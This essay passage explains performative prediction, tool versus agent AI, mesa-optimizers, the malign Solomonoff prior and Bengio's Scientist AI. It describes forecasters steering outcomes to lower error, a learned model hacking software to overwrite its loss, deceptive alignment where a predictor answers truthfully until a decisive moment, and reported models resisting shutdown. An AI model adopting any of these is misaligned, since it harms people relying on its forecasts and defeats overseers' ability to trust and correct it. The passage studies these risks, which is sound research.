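The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents even if the tools are safer, partly because waiting for a person is slow. If human review takes up half the time of each financial trade, even an instantaneous algorithm can only double the speed. People may also stop adding much. In chess tournaments that let people and computers play as teams, the human players gradually handed over most decisions to the computers, and by around 2007 human mistakes were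 increasingly deciding games.

The contrail trial at American Airlines partly supports both sides. Automatic rerouting would probably have prevented more contrails than the dispatchers did, but it would have failed to account for the turbulence that led them to reject some plans.

Gwern adds that a tool with many users changes the world even without an actuator of its own. Drivers who follow Google Maps and Waze can make traffic worse through Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars. If the drivers split evenly, the trip takes 65 minutes. Then a short link opens that lets drivers take both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. An app that finds each driver the fastest route will eventually send everyone that way, and the trip will take 80 minutes.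 No driver can save time by switching back, because the old routes now take 85.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose what to study and how long to think. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument is about performance, not safety. Many of the choices Gwern describes are also made inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on. In Skalse's terms, a system could make these choices while optimizing only its own calculations.

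Karnofsky later became less confident in tool AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls thinking that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about advanced AI, but then finding that AI researchers were not using that argument. In a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky adds that reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding the results of their actions, may make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to see how a system reaches its answers. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

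Commercial demand now pushes in the same direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense.

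## When a forecast changes the data that score it

The argument that only a search over actions supplies a goal assumes that a search for the best-fitting model compares its candidates with fixed evidence. This is nearly true for weather forecasts. A storm warning can lead an airline to cancel flights, which reduces the number of readings its aircraft send, but it doesn't change the wind those aircraft would have measured.

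People react to forecasts. A hurricane warning can empty a town, and a forecast of a heat wave can raise electricity prices before the heat arrives. If someone later trains a model on evacuations, electricity demand or prices, the data will include the effects of earlier forecasts, perhaps the model's own.

Economists worried that forecasts could change outcomes long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any authoritative forecast would change what it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still be correct after it is published.

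### Two ways to lower the same error

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ be a model's weights and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of the data that appear once people use the model. Its performative risk is its expected loss $\ell$ on those data:

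$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z; \theta)]$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data its own use produces, no other model would do better, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. In ordinary machine learning the data don't depend on $\theta$, so the two definitions are equivalent.

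Suppose that before each hurricane an agency announces the probability $q$ that a town's gas stations will run dry. A higher figure sends more drivers to fill up early, so the chance of a shortage is

$$p = 0.4 + 0.4q$$

If an agency announces a 40 percent chance of a shortage, shortages follow 56 percent of the time. If it then announces 56 percent, the frequency rises to 62.4 percent. Each round of refitting removes 60 percent of the remaining distance to $q = 2/3$, where the forecast settles because shortages occur exactly as often as the agency says.

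The expected squared error is

$$L = p(1 - q)^2 + (1 - p)q^2$$

An agency that knows how drivers react can substitute the formula for $p$ to get $L = 0.4 - 0.4q + 0.2q^2$, which falls as $q$ increases to 1.

| Announced chance | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 0.272 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

Announcing that a shortage is certain overstates the risk by 20 percentage points, but it has a lower expected error than the accurate forecast. This is because drivers react to the announcement in ways that make a shortage so likely that the prediction is usually right.

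The example adapts one about a biased coin, which Perdomo and colleagues use to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. They also prove that refitting converges if the loss is suitably curved and the data do not change too much when the model changes. In the fuel example, refitting converges because each extra percentage point in the forecast changes the chance by less than a point.

### Whether the derivative passes through the data

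Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient of the performative risk into two parts. For the fuel forecast they are

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = 2(q - p) + 0.4(1 - 2q)$$

The first part treats the chance of a shortage as fixed and measures how the error changes with the forecast. A search that uses only this part reaches the accurate forecast, 2/3. The second part is the forecast's effect on the chance, 0.4, times the chance's effect on the error, $1 - 2q$. At $q = 2/3$, the first part is zero and the second is −0.13, so a search that uses both will raise the forecast past 2/3.

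The same loss is therefore an epistemic objective if the search follows only the first part, and an interventional objective if it follows both. In the second case, the search selects an announcement partly because of the shortage it will cause by changing what drivers do. The wind forecast trained on the power bill also worked as an action, but its score included prices, whereas the fuel forecast's score measures only accuracy.

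A forecaster can lower the error by fitting the current data better or by changing the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. In a town that has been hearing a forecast of 67 percent, a forecast of 100 percent has an expected error of 0.333 on the current data, compared with 0.222 for the 67 percent forecast. But announcing 100 percent changes the data, and this steering lowers the new forecast's error to 0.2.

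Many researchers in this field want to include steering. Izzo and colleagues designed an algorithm that estimates the second part of the gradient, and argue that looking only for stable models misses the main aim of training, which is a low loss after deployment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the optimal model as typically more desirable. It is also harder to find, because the search has to consider how the data would respond to every possible model. A developer who could simulate that response well enough could run the search without deploying anything, and a predictor that covers people's reactions would make such a simulation possible.

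Influencing the outcome can also be the purpose of a forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students may not graduate so that schools can help them. Accuracy is then a poor measure of success, because a student who graduates after getting help makes the prediction look worse.

### Accurate forecasts of a bank run

Several forecasts can be accurate at once. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI announces the chance $q$ of a run on a bank, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance becomes

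$$f(q) = q - 1.5\,(q - 0.1)(q - 0.6)(q - 0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all fixed points, where $f(q) = q$, so each is accurate once published. If the newspaper starts at 50 percent and keeps refitting, the forecast falls to 10 percent. If it starts at 70 percent, the forecast rises to 90. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent, so the score is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

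A forecaster who used the forecast's influence to minimize the expected error would do something worse and announce that a run is certain. A run would then happen 94.6 percent of the time, giving an expected error of 0.054, the lowest possible.

This problem can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. Under such a rule, reporting your real belief is the only way to get the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every such rule there are situations in which the best-scoring report is inaccurate, even though exactly one accurate report exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, a best-scoring report that is not completely certain is almost never accurate. With two possible outcomes and a limit on the forecast's influence, a specially designed rule can make the inaccuracy as small as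 desired, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In the researchers' simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

A forecaster can have a good record and still have influenced the events it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, so that no efficient test could tell them apart.

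If people's response to a forecast changes suddenly at some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a grid operator brings in extra power only when the announced chance of a blackout is above 60 percent, and the extra power cuts the real chance from 80 percent to 10. Repeated refitting will make the forecast alternate between 80 and 10 percent forever. Announcing 60 percent gives the lowest expected squared error, 0.20, but the operator then brings in no extra power and the real chance of a blackout stays at 80 percent. Announcing 61 percent would prevent most blackouts, but its expected squared error is 0.35.

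### Why ordinary training fits the map to the territory

A loss measures the mismatch between predictions and the world, and changing either one can reduce the mismatch. Demski (2019) asks in *Partial Agency* why training nevertheless tends to change only the predictions, and calls this tendency directionality.

Ordinary supervised training handles questions one at a time. Suppose part of a neural network distorts the answer to one question, which adds 0.05 to the loss, and the distortion makes a later question easier, which reduces the loss by 0.2. The update after the first question weakens the distortion because it made that answer worse. The update after the later question strengthens whatever produced the easy answer. Other parts of the network can produce the same easy answer without having distorted anything, so they share the 0.2 reduction without the 0.05 increase.

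Demski compares these other parts to parasites because they grow at the expense of the part that does the manipulating. Once that part has weakened enough, the later question is no longer easy. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tracks how actions affect later rewards, so it can reinforce the first answer for its later benefit. Demski thinks it is good that supervised training gives up this potential accuracy, because we want predictions to fit the world rather than the reverse.

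The protection can fail if the patterns that manipulate the later question also happen to exploit it. Demski presents the argument as a rough intuition and leaves open whether anyone can make it precise.

The fuel forecast is a simpler case, in which an announcement affects the outcome it predicts rather than a later question. After the hurricane, the agency records whether the stations ran dry. Ordinary training moves the forecast toward that recorded outcome without calculating what the outcome would have been after a different announcement, so it follows only the first part of the gradient.

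### Tampering with the recorded loss

In the comments on *Partial Agency*, the researcher Wei Dai objected that a trained network could still cheat on the current question. Training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that runs a search with its own objective, such as putting a low number in the memory location that stores the loss. For a long time, answering well would be the best way to do this. A capable enough system might instead output a string that exploits a flaw in the software that reads it, take over the computer, and overwrite the loss or the correct answer.

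Evan Hubinger, lead author on the learned optimization paper, replied that this would be very surprising. Hubinger expects learned objectives to be simple and easy to define from a system's inputs. For example, evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a concern for spreading their DNA, because they would have needed a complicated model of the world to represent that concern. An objective about a memory location would similarly require a detailed model of the computer. Hubinger made an exception for systems that deliberately deceive their trainers, but considered that a separate problem.

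Wei Dai answered that simple objectives would produce worse scores on sufficiently varied data, so enough further training might favor the objective about the memory location. Demski thought Hubinger was probably right about what would happen, but accepted Wei Dai's logical point that ignoring effects on later questions during training does not guarantee that a system will reduce its loss only by improving its predictions. Another commenter described how a system could start with the right goal, learn that accurate answers always coincide with certain values in memory, and gradually come to pursue those values instead.

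### Predict-O-Matic

Demski turned these disagreements into a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, which follows the original essay in Demski's 2019 series *Partial Agency*. In the story, a company has built a machine that predicts almost anything and learns by reducing its prediction error. The company's staff argue about what the machine will do once people start acting on its predictions.

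An intern worries that the machine may have to choose among several self-fulfilling answers. A mathematician points out that each update moves the machine's answers toward what would have been correct in the past. Unlike reinforcement learning, this process doesn't involve planning for a good score, and it could go in circles or wander without finding a self-fulfilling answer. An economist compares the learning process to a prediction market, which is more worrying because traders can profit by causing surprising events that only they knew to bet on. An engineer suggests that a process designed to reduce error in one way might increase it in another.

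The ending hints that something inside the machine has learned to manipulate its own training. Demski later explained that the ending was partly meant to show that none of the characters was right, and reported being very uncertain about the answer.

Demski also pointed out that a self-fulfilling forecast can develop even if nothing searches for it. If someone tends to do whatever the machine predicts, their behavior becomes more regular. The next predictions are then more confident, which makes the behavior more regular still. The fuel forecast reached 67 percent in much the same way.

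### Training choices that exposed the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning systems start to change their own data. They call an incentive present if a behavior would improve the score, and hidden if training would not find that behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited experience.

In the first test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable on the next round. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current round but reduced the error on the next. A model trained with ordinary gradient descent did not raise its guess to get this later reduction.

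The team then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but the models often learned to give up accuracy now to make the task easier later. This happened more with large populations and with short intervals between replacements.

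The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The team set the agents to maximize only the current reward, so they should always have defected. Agents trained with REINFORCE and no outer training process did so, but population-based training again led many agents to cooperate with their future selves.

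Further experiments identified two separate causes. One was an outer loop with a longer time horizon. When REINFORCE replaced population-based training in the outer loop, cooperation appeared if rewards were summed over several rounds, but not if only one round counted.

The other cause was a correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. The team tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so Q-learning can assign cooperation a higher value even when it ignores future rewards.

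Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender whose suggestions changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but also made readers' interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused larger changes than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 percent, but smaller changes when accuracy was low. The researchers built the shifts in readership into the simulation, so the experiment shows that the training method can amplify such shifts but does not measure how large they are on real websites.

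The team tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of a manipulation went to a different learner. This reduced manipulation to nearly the ordinary level in the first two tests, although agents in small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in the news recommender.

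### Training on fixed data

The simplest remedy is to train a model only on data from before its deployment. Its predictions can't change those data, so training doesn't reward it for influencing the world. GraphCast, for example, was trained on past weather. Bengio and colleagues want training for Scientist AI to have a related property, consequence invariance, which means that the effects of deployed predictions never influence which predictor training selects.

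Old records become less useful as the world changes, though. An agency that updates its fuel forecast after every hurricane will use data that its own announcements have affected. Even a fixed set of records may contain the effects of other people's forecasts, so a model could learn that confident predictions of shortages tend to come true.

Fixed data also do not determine how a model will answer questions about events that its answers could affect. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider a model that has learned to match its answers to its beliefs but has not learned to improve its score by changing the world. If it correctly models the effect of its answer, it may keep adjusting the answer until it matches the result the model expects that answer to produce. This answer would be a fixed point, but it could as easily be the 90 percent chance of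 a bank run as the 10 percent chance. Treutlein and Hudson therefore consider it safest to ask only about things the model cannot influence.

### Scoring forecasts nobody saw

Another method keeps some forecasts secret and trains only on those. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke developed this idea as the "counterfactual oracle" (an oracle is an AI that only answers questions). In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) explains it as ordinary training on a random selection of cases. If a case is selected, nobody reads the forecast, and an automatic system later compares it with the outcome. Otherwise, people read the forecast, but it never enters the training data.

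A secret forecast can't affect its own score, but it predicts only what will happen if nobody hears it. Suppose drivers react to silence as they would to a forecast of zero, so shortages follow 40 percent of secret forecasts. The model will learn to forecast 40 percent, but when the agency publishes this figure, the chance of a shortage will rise to 56 percent.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) examines a similar predictor, which estimates what would happen if nobody deployed it. It does not minimize performative risk, but under certain conditions retraining does not change it. That makes it a useful baseline for deciding whether to intervene, as long as users remember that it leaves out the effect of publishing the forecast.

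If an agency withheld a tenth of its hurricane forecasts for training, some towns would get no warning, but if it withheld very few, it would have little to train on. Other forecasters can also undermine the method. If several agencies use it but keep different forecasts secret, one agency's published forecast may affect the outcome used to score another's secret forecast. And since published forecasts are never scored, training won't correct a model that behaves differently when it predicts that people will read its answer.

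### Blocking gradients

A developer can also let published forecasts into the training data but prevent the gradient from passing through their effects. The machine-learning command for this, usually called "stop-gradient" or "detach", uses a number's value in a calculation but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. Applying it to $p$ in the fuel example removes the second part of the gradient and leaves $2(q - p)$. Treutlein and Hudson show that, with a strictly proper score, a forecast is stable under this rule exactly when it is accurate.

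Ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes has the same effect without the command, because the recorded outcomes are already constants. If an agency announces that a shortage is certain and shortages follow 80 percent of the time, training on the records will lower the forecast.

Trial and error brings the drivers' response back into training, because each score already includes it. Suppose a program tries announcements at random and makes those with good scores more likely, as policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning do. Announcing 100 percent gives an average error of 0.2, while announcing 67 percent gives 0.222, so the program will drift toward 100 percent without ever calculating how drivers respond.

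Blocking the gradient also means that the starting point and the details of training determine which of several accurate forecasts the model reaches. Treutlein and Hudson prefer this to letting a system choose the forecast that best serves some goal, but it does little to help a bank whose model happens to start at 70 percent.

Blocking the gradient within a training run also doesn't affect decisions that people make between runs. Suppose a company tries two fuel forecasting models in similar towns, one that announces 67 percent and one that, through an accident of training, always announces 100 percent. After enough hurricanes, the second will have the lower average error. If the company keeps the model with the better record, it will keep the one that causes more shortages, even if it blocked the gradient when training both.

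## When the search over hypotheses could find an agent

The fuel model that causes shortages has no aims, and the company keeps it only because of its record. But the argument that only a search over actions supplies a goal depends on predictors never having aims. A predictor is also the product of a search, over hypotheses. If that search can reach models with goals, and some of them fit the data well, it could return one.

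Whether a search over hypotheses could find an agent depends on what the search can vary as well as on its cost function. The cost function alone isn't enough to tell, because estimating a past state and training a network can use the same one.

### States, weights and programs

In 4D-Var, a candidate is a list of temperatures, winds and other quantities. The weather model does all the calculating, and it uses every number in the list as a weather quantity. A bad list can lead to a bad forecast, but it can't make plans, and the next estimate soon replaces it.

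A candidate set of network weights defines a computation that people also use on inputs that weren't in the training data. In the one-number example, the fitted state of 11 describes a single occasion, while a fitted multiplier gives a prediction for any input. Two networks can therefore agree on all the training data but differ on new inputs. A large enough network could run a search as part of its computation.

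Arbitrary programs are even less limited. They can run for any length of time, and a short program can simulate a large, complicated world.

| Search space | What a candidate can do | Could it contain an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric states | Describe the weather at one time | No |
| Weights of a network | Perform a limited amount of computation on any input | Possibly, if the network is large enough |
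| Arbitrary programs | Perform any computation, for any length of time | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar contrast for mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that run a search with an objective of their own. A lookup table that learns the right output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer, but the shortest program that solves a task could more plausibly be one. The researchers are less sure how strongly realistic training methods favor mesa-optimizers.

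### How training could produce an inner search

A search can be a compact way to handle many situations. Listing every turn through one long maze takes more space than describing a general method for solving mazes. Training biased toward short solutions might therefore find the general method, even if it uses only one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model of when an inner search pays off. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in total and has to cover $N$ situations that each need different behavior. A learned search adds $x$ bits in whatever situation it meets, but training must spend $f(x)$ bits to build it. Each situation then receives

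$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose that $P$ is 1,000 bits, and that building a search uses 200 of them but adds 10 bits in every situation. With ten situations, each receives 100 bits without the search and 90 with it, so training does better by tuning the behavior directly. With a hundred situations, each receives 10 bits without the search and 18 with it. Training does better by building the search when there are more than 20 situations.

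The inner search may not have the objective its developers intended, because training checks only the model's outputs. In one of the paper's examples, developers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks doors. The developers would discover the difference only when the agent encountered a blue door and a red object that wasn't a door.

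A predictor with a hidden aim could be harder to detect. It might answer accurately because accuracy keeps people using it, and give a false answer only when that served its aim better. If no such case came up in training, its record would match an honest predictor's, and more data of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. In 2019 they wrote that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

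Some features of training should make an inner search more likely. Predicting people may require a model of how they pursue goals, and a network could reuse that model to pursue goals itself. Memory also makes an inner search more likely, because it lets the search continue over several steps. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on a model's length to favor mesa-optimizers and a penalty on its running time to discourage them.

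### Agents inside a universal prior

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a search with a strong preference for short programs and no penalty on running time. It uses the Solomonoff prior, an idealized rule that gives a sequence of data $s$ a weight of

$$\sum_{p \text{ prints } s} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. To predict the next bit of data, we compare the total weight of the programs that print the data followed by a 1 with the total for those that print it followed by a 0. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits longer than its rival counts about a thousandth as much. No computer can calculate the prior exactly.

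Christiano argued that this prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside some of the programs could take control of its predictions. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type. One program simulates our universe and picks out the typing. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have worked out what the person will type. The argument that the second program could have a large weight runs roughly as follows:

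1. Very short programs can simulate universes with simple laws.
2. Agents with goals will evolve in some of these universes and gain control of many resources.
3. Some of them will realize that people elsewhere use the prior to make important decisions, and will want to influence those decisions.
4. They can write their predictions in a place that a short program would read as its output.
5. They will predict accurately until a decision that matters to them, and then give whatever answer serves their goals.

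Xu illustrates the first premise with Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off by simple rules. Xu roughly estimates that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and an instruction for which cell to read might take only 16 bytes to specify. Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes and compares this with the data behind an important decision, which would be at least a million bytes.

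The agents may also have an advantage over the direct program, which must pick out one person's typing from everything else in the universe. The agents can concentrate on important decisions made with a version of the prior that favors their own universe. Xu's guesses imply that between one in a billion and one in a trillion cases qualify. Ignoring the rest would make up for a program about 30 to 40 bits longer.

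### Replies to the argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns harmful need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because the change doesn't have to be written into the program. The program contains only the laws of a universe, and the agents who evolve there think of the strategy themselves. The same argument applies to a mesa-optimizer whose objective gives it a reason to predict well for now.

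Agents with different goals might cancel out one another's influence. But the prior gives short programs so much more weight that one simple universe could dominate a given decision. The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. The prior does not penalize long running times, but the agents would have to use their own resources to simulate other universes. Xu replies that using those resources once might give them influence over many universes.

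Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Wyeth now partly accepts the argument. Wyeth had thought that a sound method of inference would give such agents no more weight than they deserved. But the Solomonoff prior ignores the fact that something in the world must be doing the predicting, so it does not favor data from an inhabited planet over data from the inside of a star. The direct program therefore needs bits to specify an inhabited planet, while agents who care only about decision-makers get much of that information without extra bits.

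Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the argument depends on many demanding conditions. The agents' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power. The agents must care about other universes and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Their weight should also fall over time, as important moments pass without any interference.

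A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested limiting the length and running time of the programs. The total error then exceeds that of any efficient predictor $K$ bits long by at most about $K$ bits. Another commenter objected that this limits only the total, so an agent could choose when to make its errors. Suppose $K$ is 1,000. Giving a 1 percent chance to something that then happens adds 6.6 bits to the error, so the limit allows about 150 such errors. Each would cut the agent's weight to about a hundredth of an accurate rival's, but a single error at the right moment might be enough for the agent's purposes.

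A limit on running time rules out most simulated universes. A neural network does too little computing per answer to simulate the history of a civilization, so Christiano's agents are a poor model of what might be inside the network. An inner search needs much less computing, and it could have the same reason as those agents to predict well while waiting for an opportunity.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

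Both worries apply to Bengio's Scientist AI, because its training target uses a prior that favors short descriptions of the world and its predictor would be a neural network. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from LawZero, the research organization behind the proposal, describes the strategy as limiting a system's goal-directedness and ability to act while developing its intelligence.

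Bengio and colleagues train the predictor to estimate how probable a statement $y$ is in a context $x$. The target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ records. For example, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* imagines someone entering the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and receiving the answer 0.05. The training loss is zero only if every answer equals the posterior. The team calls such answers honest, although they can still be wrong.

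Most written records enter the data as claims, with their source and date. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter as facts. But people will want to ask about facts even on subjects where nearly all the records are claims, so training treats the truth of each claim as a hidden variable that may help explain why someone made it.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a road is flooded. A local reporter would report a flood 80 percent of the time when there is one and 5 percent of the time when there isn't. A flood report from this reporter raises the probability of a flood to 64 percent. A report from someone who is equally likely to announce a flood either way leaves it at 10 percent. A model that only imitates text could write a convincing flood report without estimating whether the road is flooded.

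A component called the Explainer proposes other hidden statements that might account for the records, and the predictor estimates their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to dominate these explanations because one fact can explain many reports. They say this assumption needs testing.

### Keeping consequences out of training

Consequence invariance, the requirement that a prediction's effects never influence training, also applies to the choice between saved versions of the predictor. It would stop the fuel company from keeping a model because of its record after deployment, though the outcomes recorded then may still enter the data for a later training run.

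Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Their definition exchanges possible futures that share the same past and have the same prior probability, and requires training to treat a predictor and its counterpart in the exchanged futures alike.

For example, a marker starts at 0 and moves left or right at random, but the published forecast affects the odds. A predictor that pushed the marker toward +5 from every position would have a mirror image that pushed it toward −5. If left and right are equally likely in the prior, training should not favor either predictor, and a predictor that treated both directions alike could not push toward +5. Pushing toward 0 is its own mirror image, however, so this symmetry does not rule it out, as the researchers acknowledge.

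The predictor may still forecast the effects of publishing an answer. In the bank run example, it could determine that forecasts of 10 and 90 percent would each come true if published. Code outside the predictor would then choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the less harmful one.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The team defines this as a predictor that, even behind its guardrail, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. To bound the chance of getting one, they sort predictors into bands with similar training loss. If $\nu_t$ gives the probabilities of the predictors that training may have reached by step $t$, their theorem is

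$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the share in any band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at most one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is at most a thousand, the share after training is at most one in a million in every band, so the overall chance of a dangerous predictor is also at most one in a million.

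The argument therefore depends on both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm requires it to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 people. If 1 percent of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all.

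The errors of a mesa-optimizer would not be independent, because a single aim could produce all of them. If one predictor in a million had such an aim, the share of harmful predictors would be one in a million, however many errors the harm required. The team offers the tiny figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A more detailed version of the argument allows for coordinated patterns of error, but the team notes that harmful predictors might not be rare if those patterns barely affected the loss.

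They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because consequence invariance removes any direct signal favoring dangerous predictors. Dangerousness could still correlate with something that training does respond to, such as gradient size. They suggest checking whether such features distinguish stand-ins for dangerous predictors from other models with similar loss.

Neither factor is easy to measure. A network with random weights almost never predicts well, so ordinary sampling reveals little about the low-loss bands. Researchers could search those bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but the claim would remain unproven if the search found none.

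### What the theorem assumes and excludes

The safety argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time does not guarantee this. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, well below the limit for a single answer. If the effects add up, a 1 percent probability of harm rises to 60 percent.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it can't reveal hazards that the data and prior fail to capture. This limit matters for Christiano's argument. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. They add that if a hypothesis of this kind came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the predictor how it explains the data, and the hypothesis's high estimates of harm would make the guardrail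 more cautious.

That reply is persuasive when the posterior predicts an agent's plans, but weaker when the agent controls the predictions, since it could also keep the estimates of harm low. The team mainly addresses this possibility by assuming that the prior is neutral and that nobody has chosen the data to steer the result.

The guarantees do not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or people using accurate answers to do harm. They also do not cover interactions among several predictors, or agents built around the predictor, even if those agents' goals are written in human-readable code.

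### Doubts about separating facts from claims

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay on the proposal, argues that a model needs human text to learn enough about the world, but that this text will also teach it to play malicious characters. Attaching a source to every claim is meant to prevent this. The critic doubts that anyone can build a precise language that matches reality, since researchers have tried for decades. The 2026 paper avoids that task by using ordinary language, but this leaves statements ambiguous, and the predictor has to treat the ambiguity as uncertainty.

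Deciding what counts as a fact is also difficult. LawZero's example of a fact is that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Most people know this from published studies, but Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as claims. Somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to reclassify a claim as a fact. If they reclassify a false claim, the predictor will treat it as settled.

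The critic also argues that nobody can learn what causes what without making assumptions or taking actions. A commenter replied that some assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects. Records of other people's experiments would help too. But the critic, like Gwern, expects systems that can choose what to investigate to outperform those that can't.

Even an accurate answer could lead to an agent. The critic suggests that if the system were asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the work. The guardrail could withhold the plan, but only if the predictor detected the danger.

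### Evidence from language models

Bengio and colleagues leave experiments on their design to future work. The closest evidence comes from language models, which first learn by predicting text. LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that training AI systems on text that mentions undesirable behavior makes them more likely to behave that way. The finding supports the concern that a predictor can pick up behavior from descriptions of it, but it does not show that the models had hidden aims or that labeling the text with its source would have prevented the problem.

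In other experiments, models behave more as if they were pursuing a goal. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. In 2026, Schlatter and colleagues reported that some leading models resist shutdown when they have an unfinished task. But developers usually train such models with rewards as well as prediction, so these results can't show what prediction alone does.

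Researchers could test this directly by training two models on the same text, one with the claims attributed to their sources and one without, and placing both in the same wrapper. Bengio's team suggests a cheaper experiment of retraining an existing language model with their data and objective. They would not build the final system this way, because a model trained on ordinary text might already have learned to imitate human aims.

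### Why a weather model is an easy case

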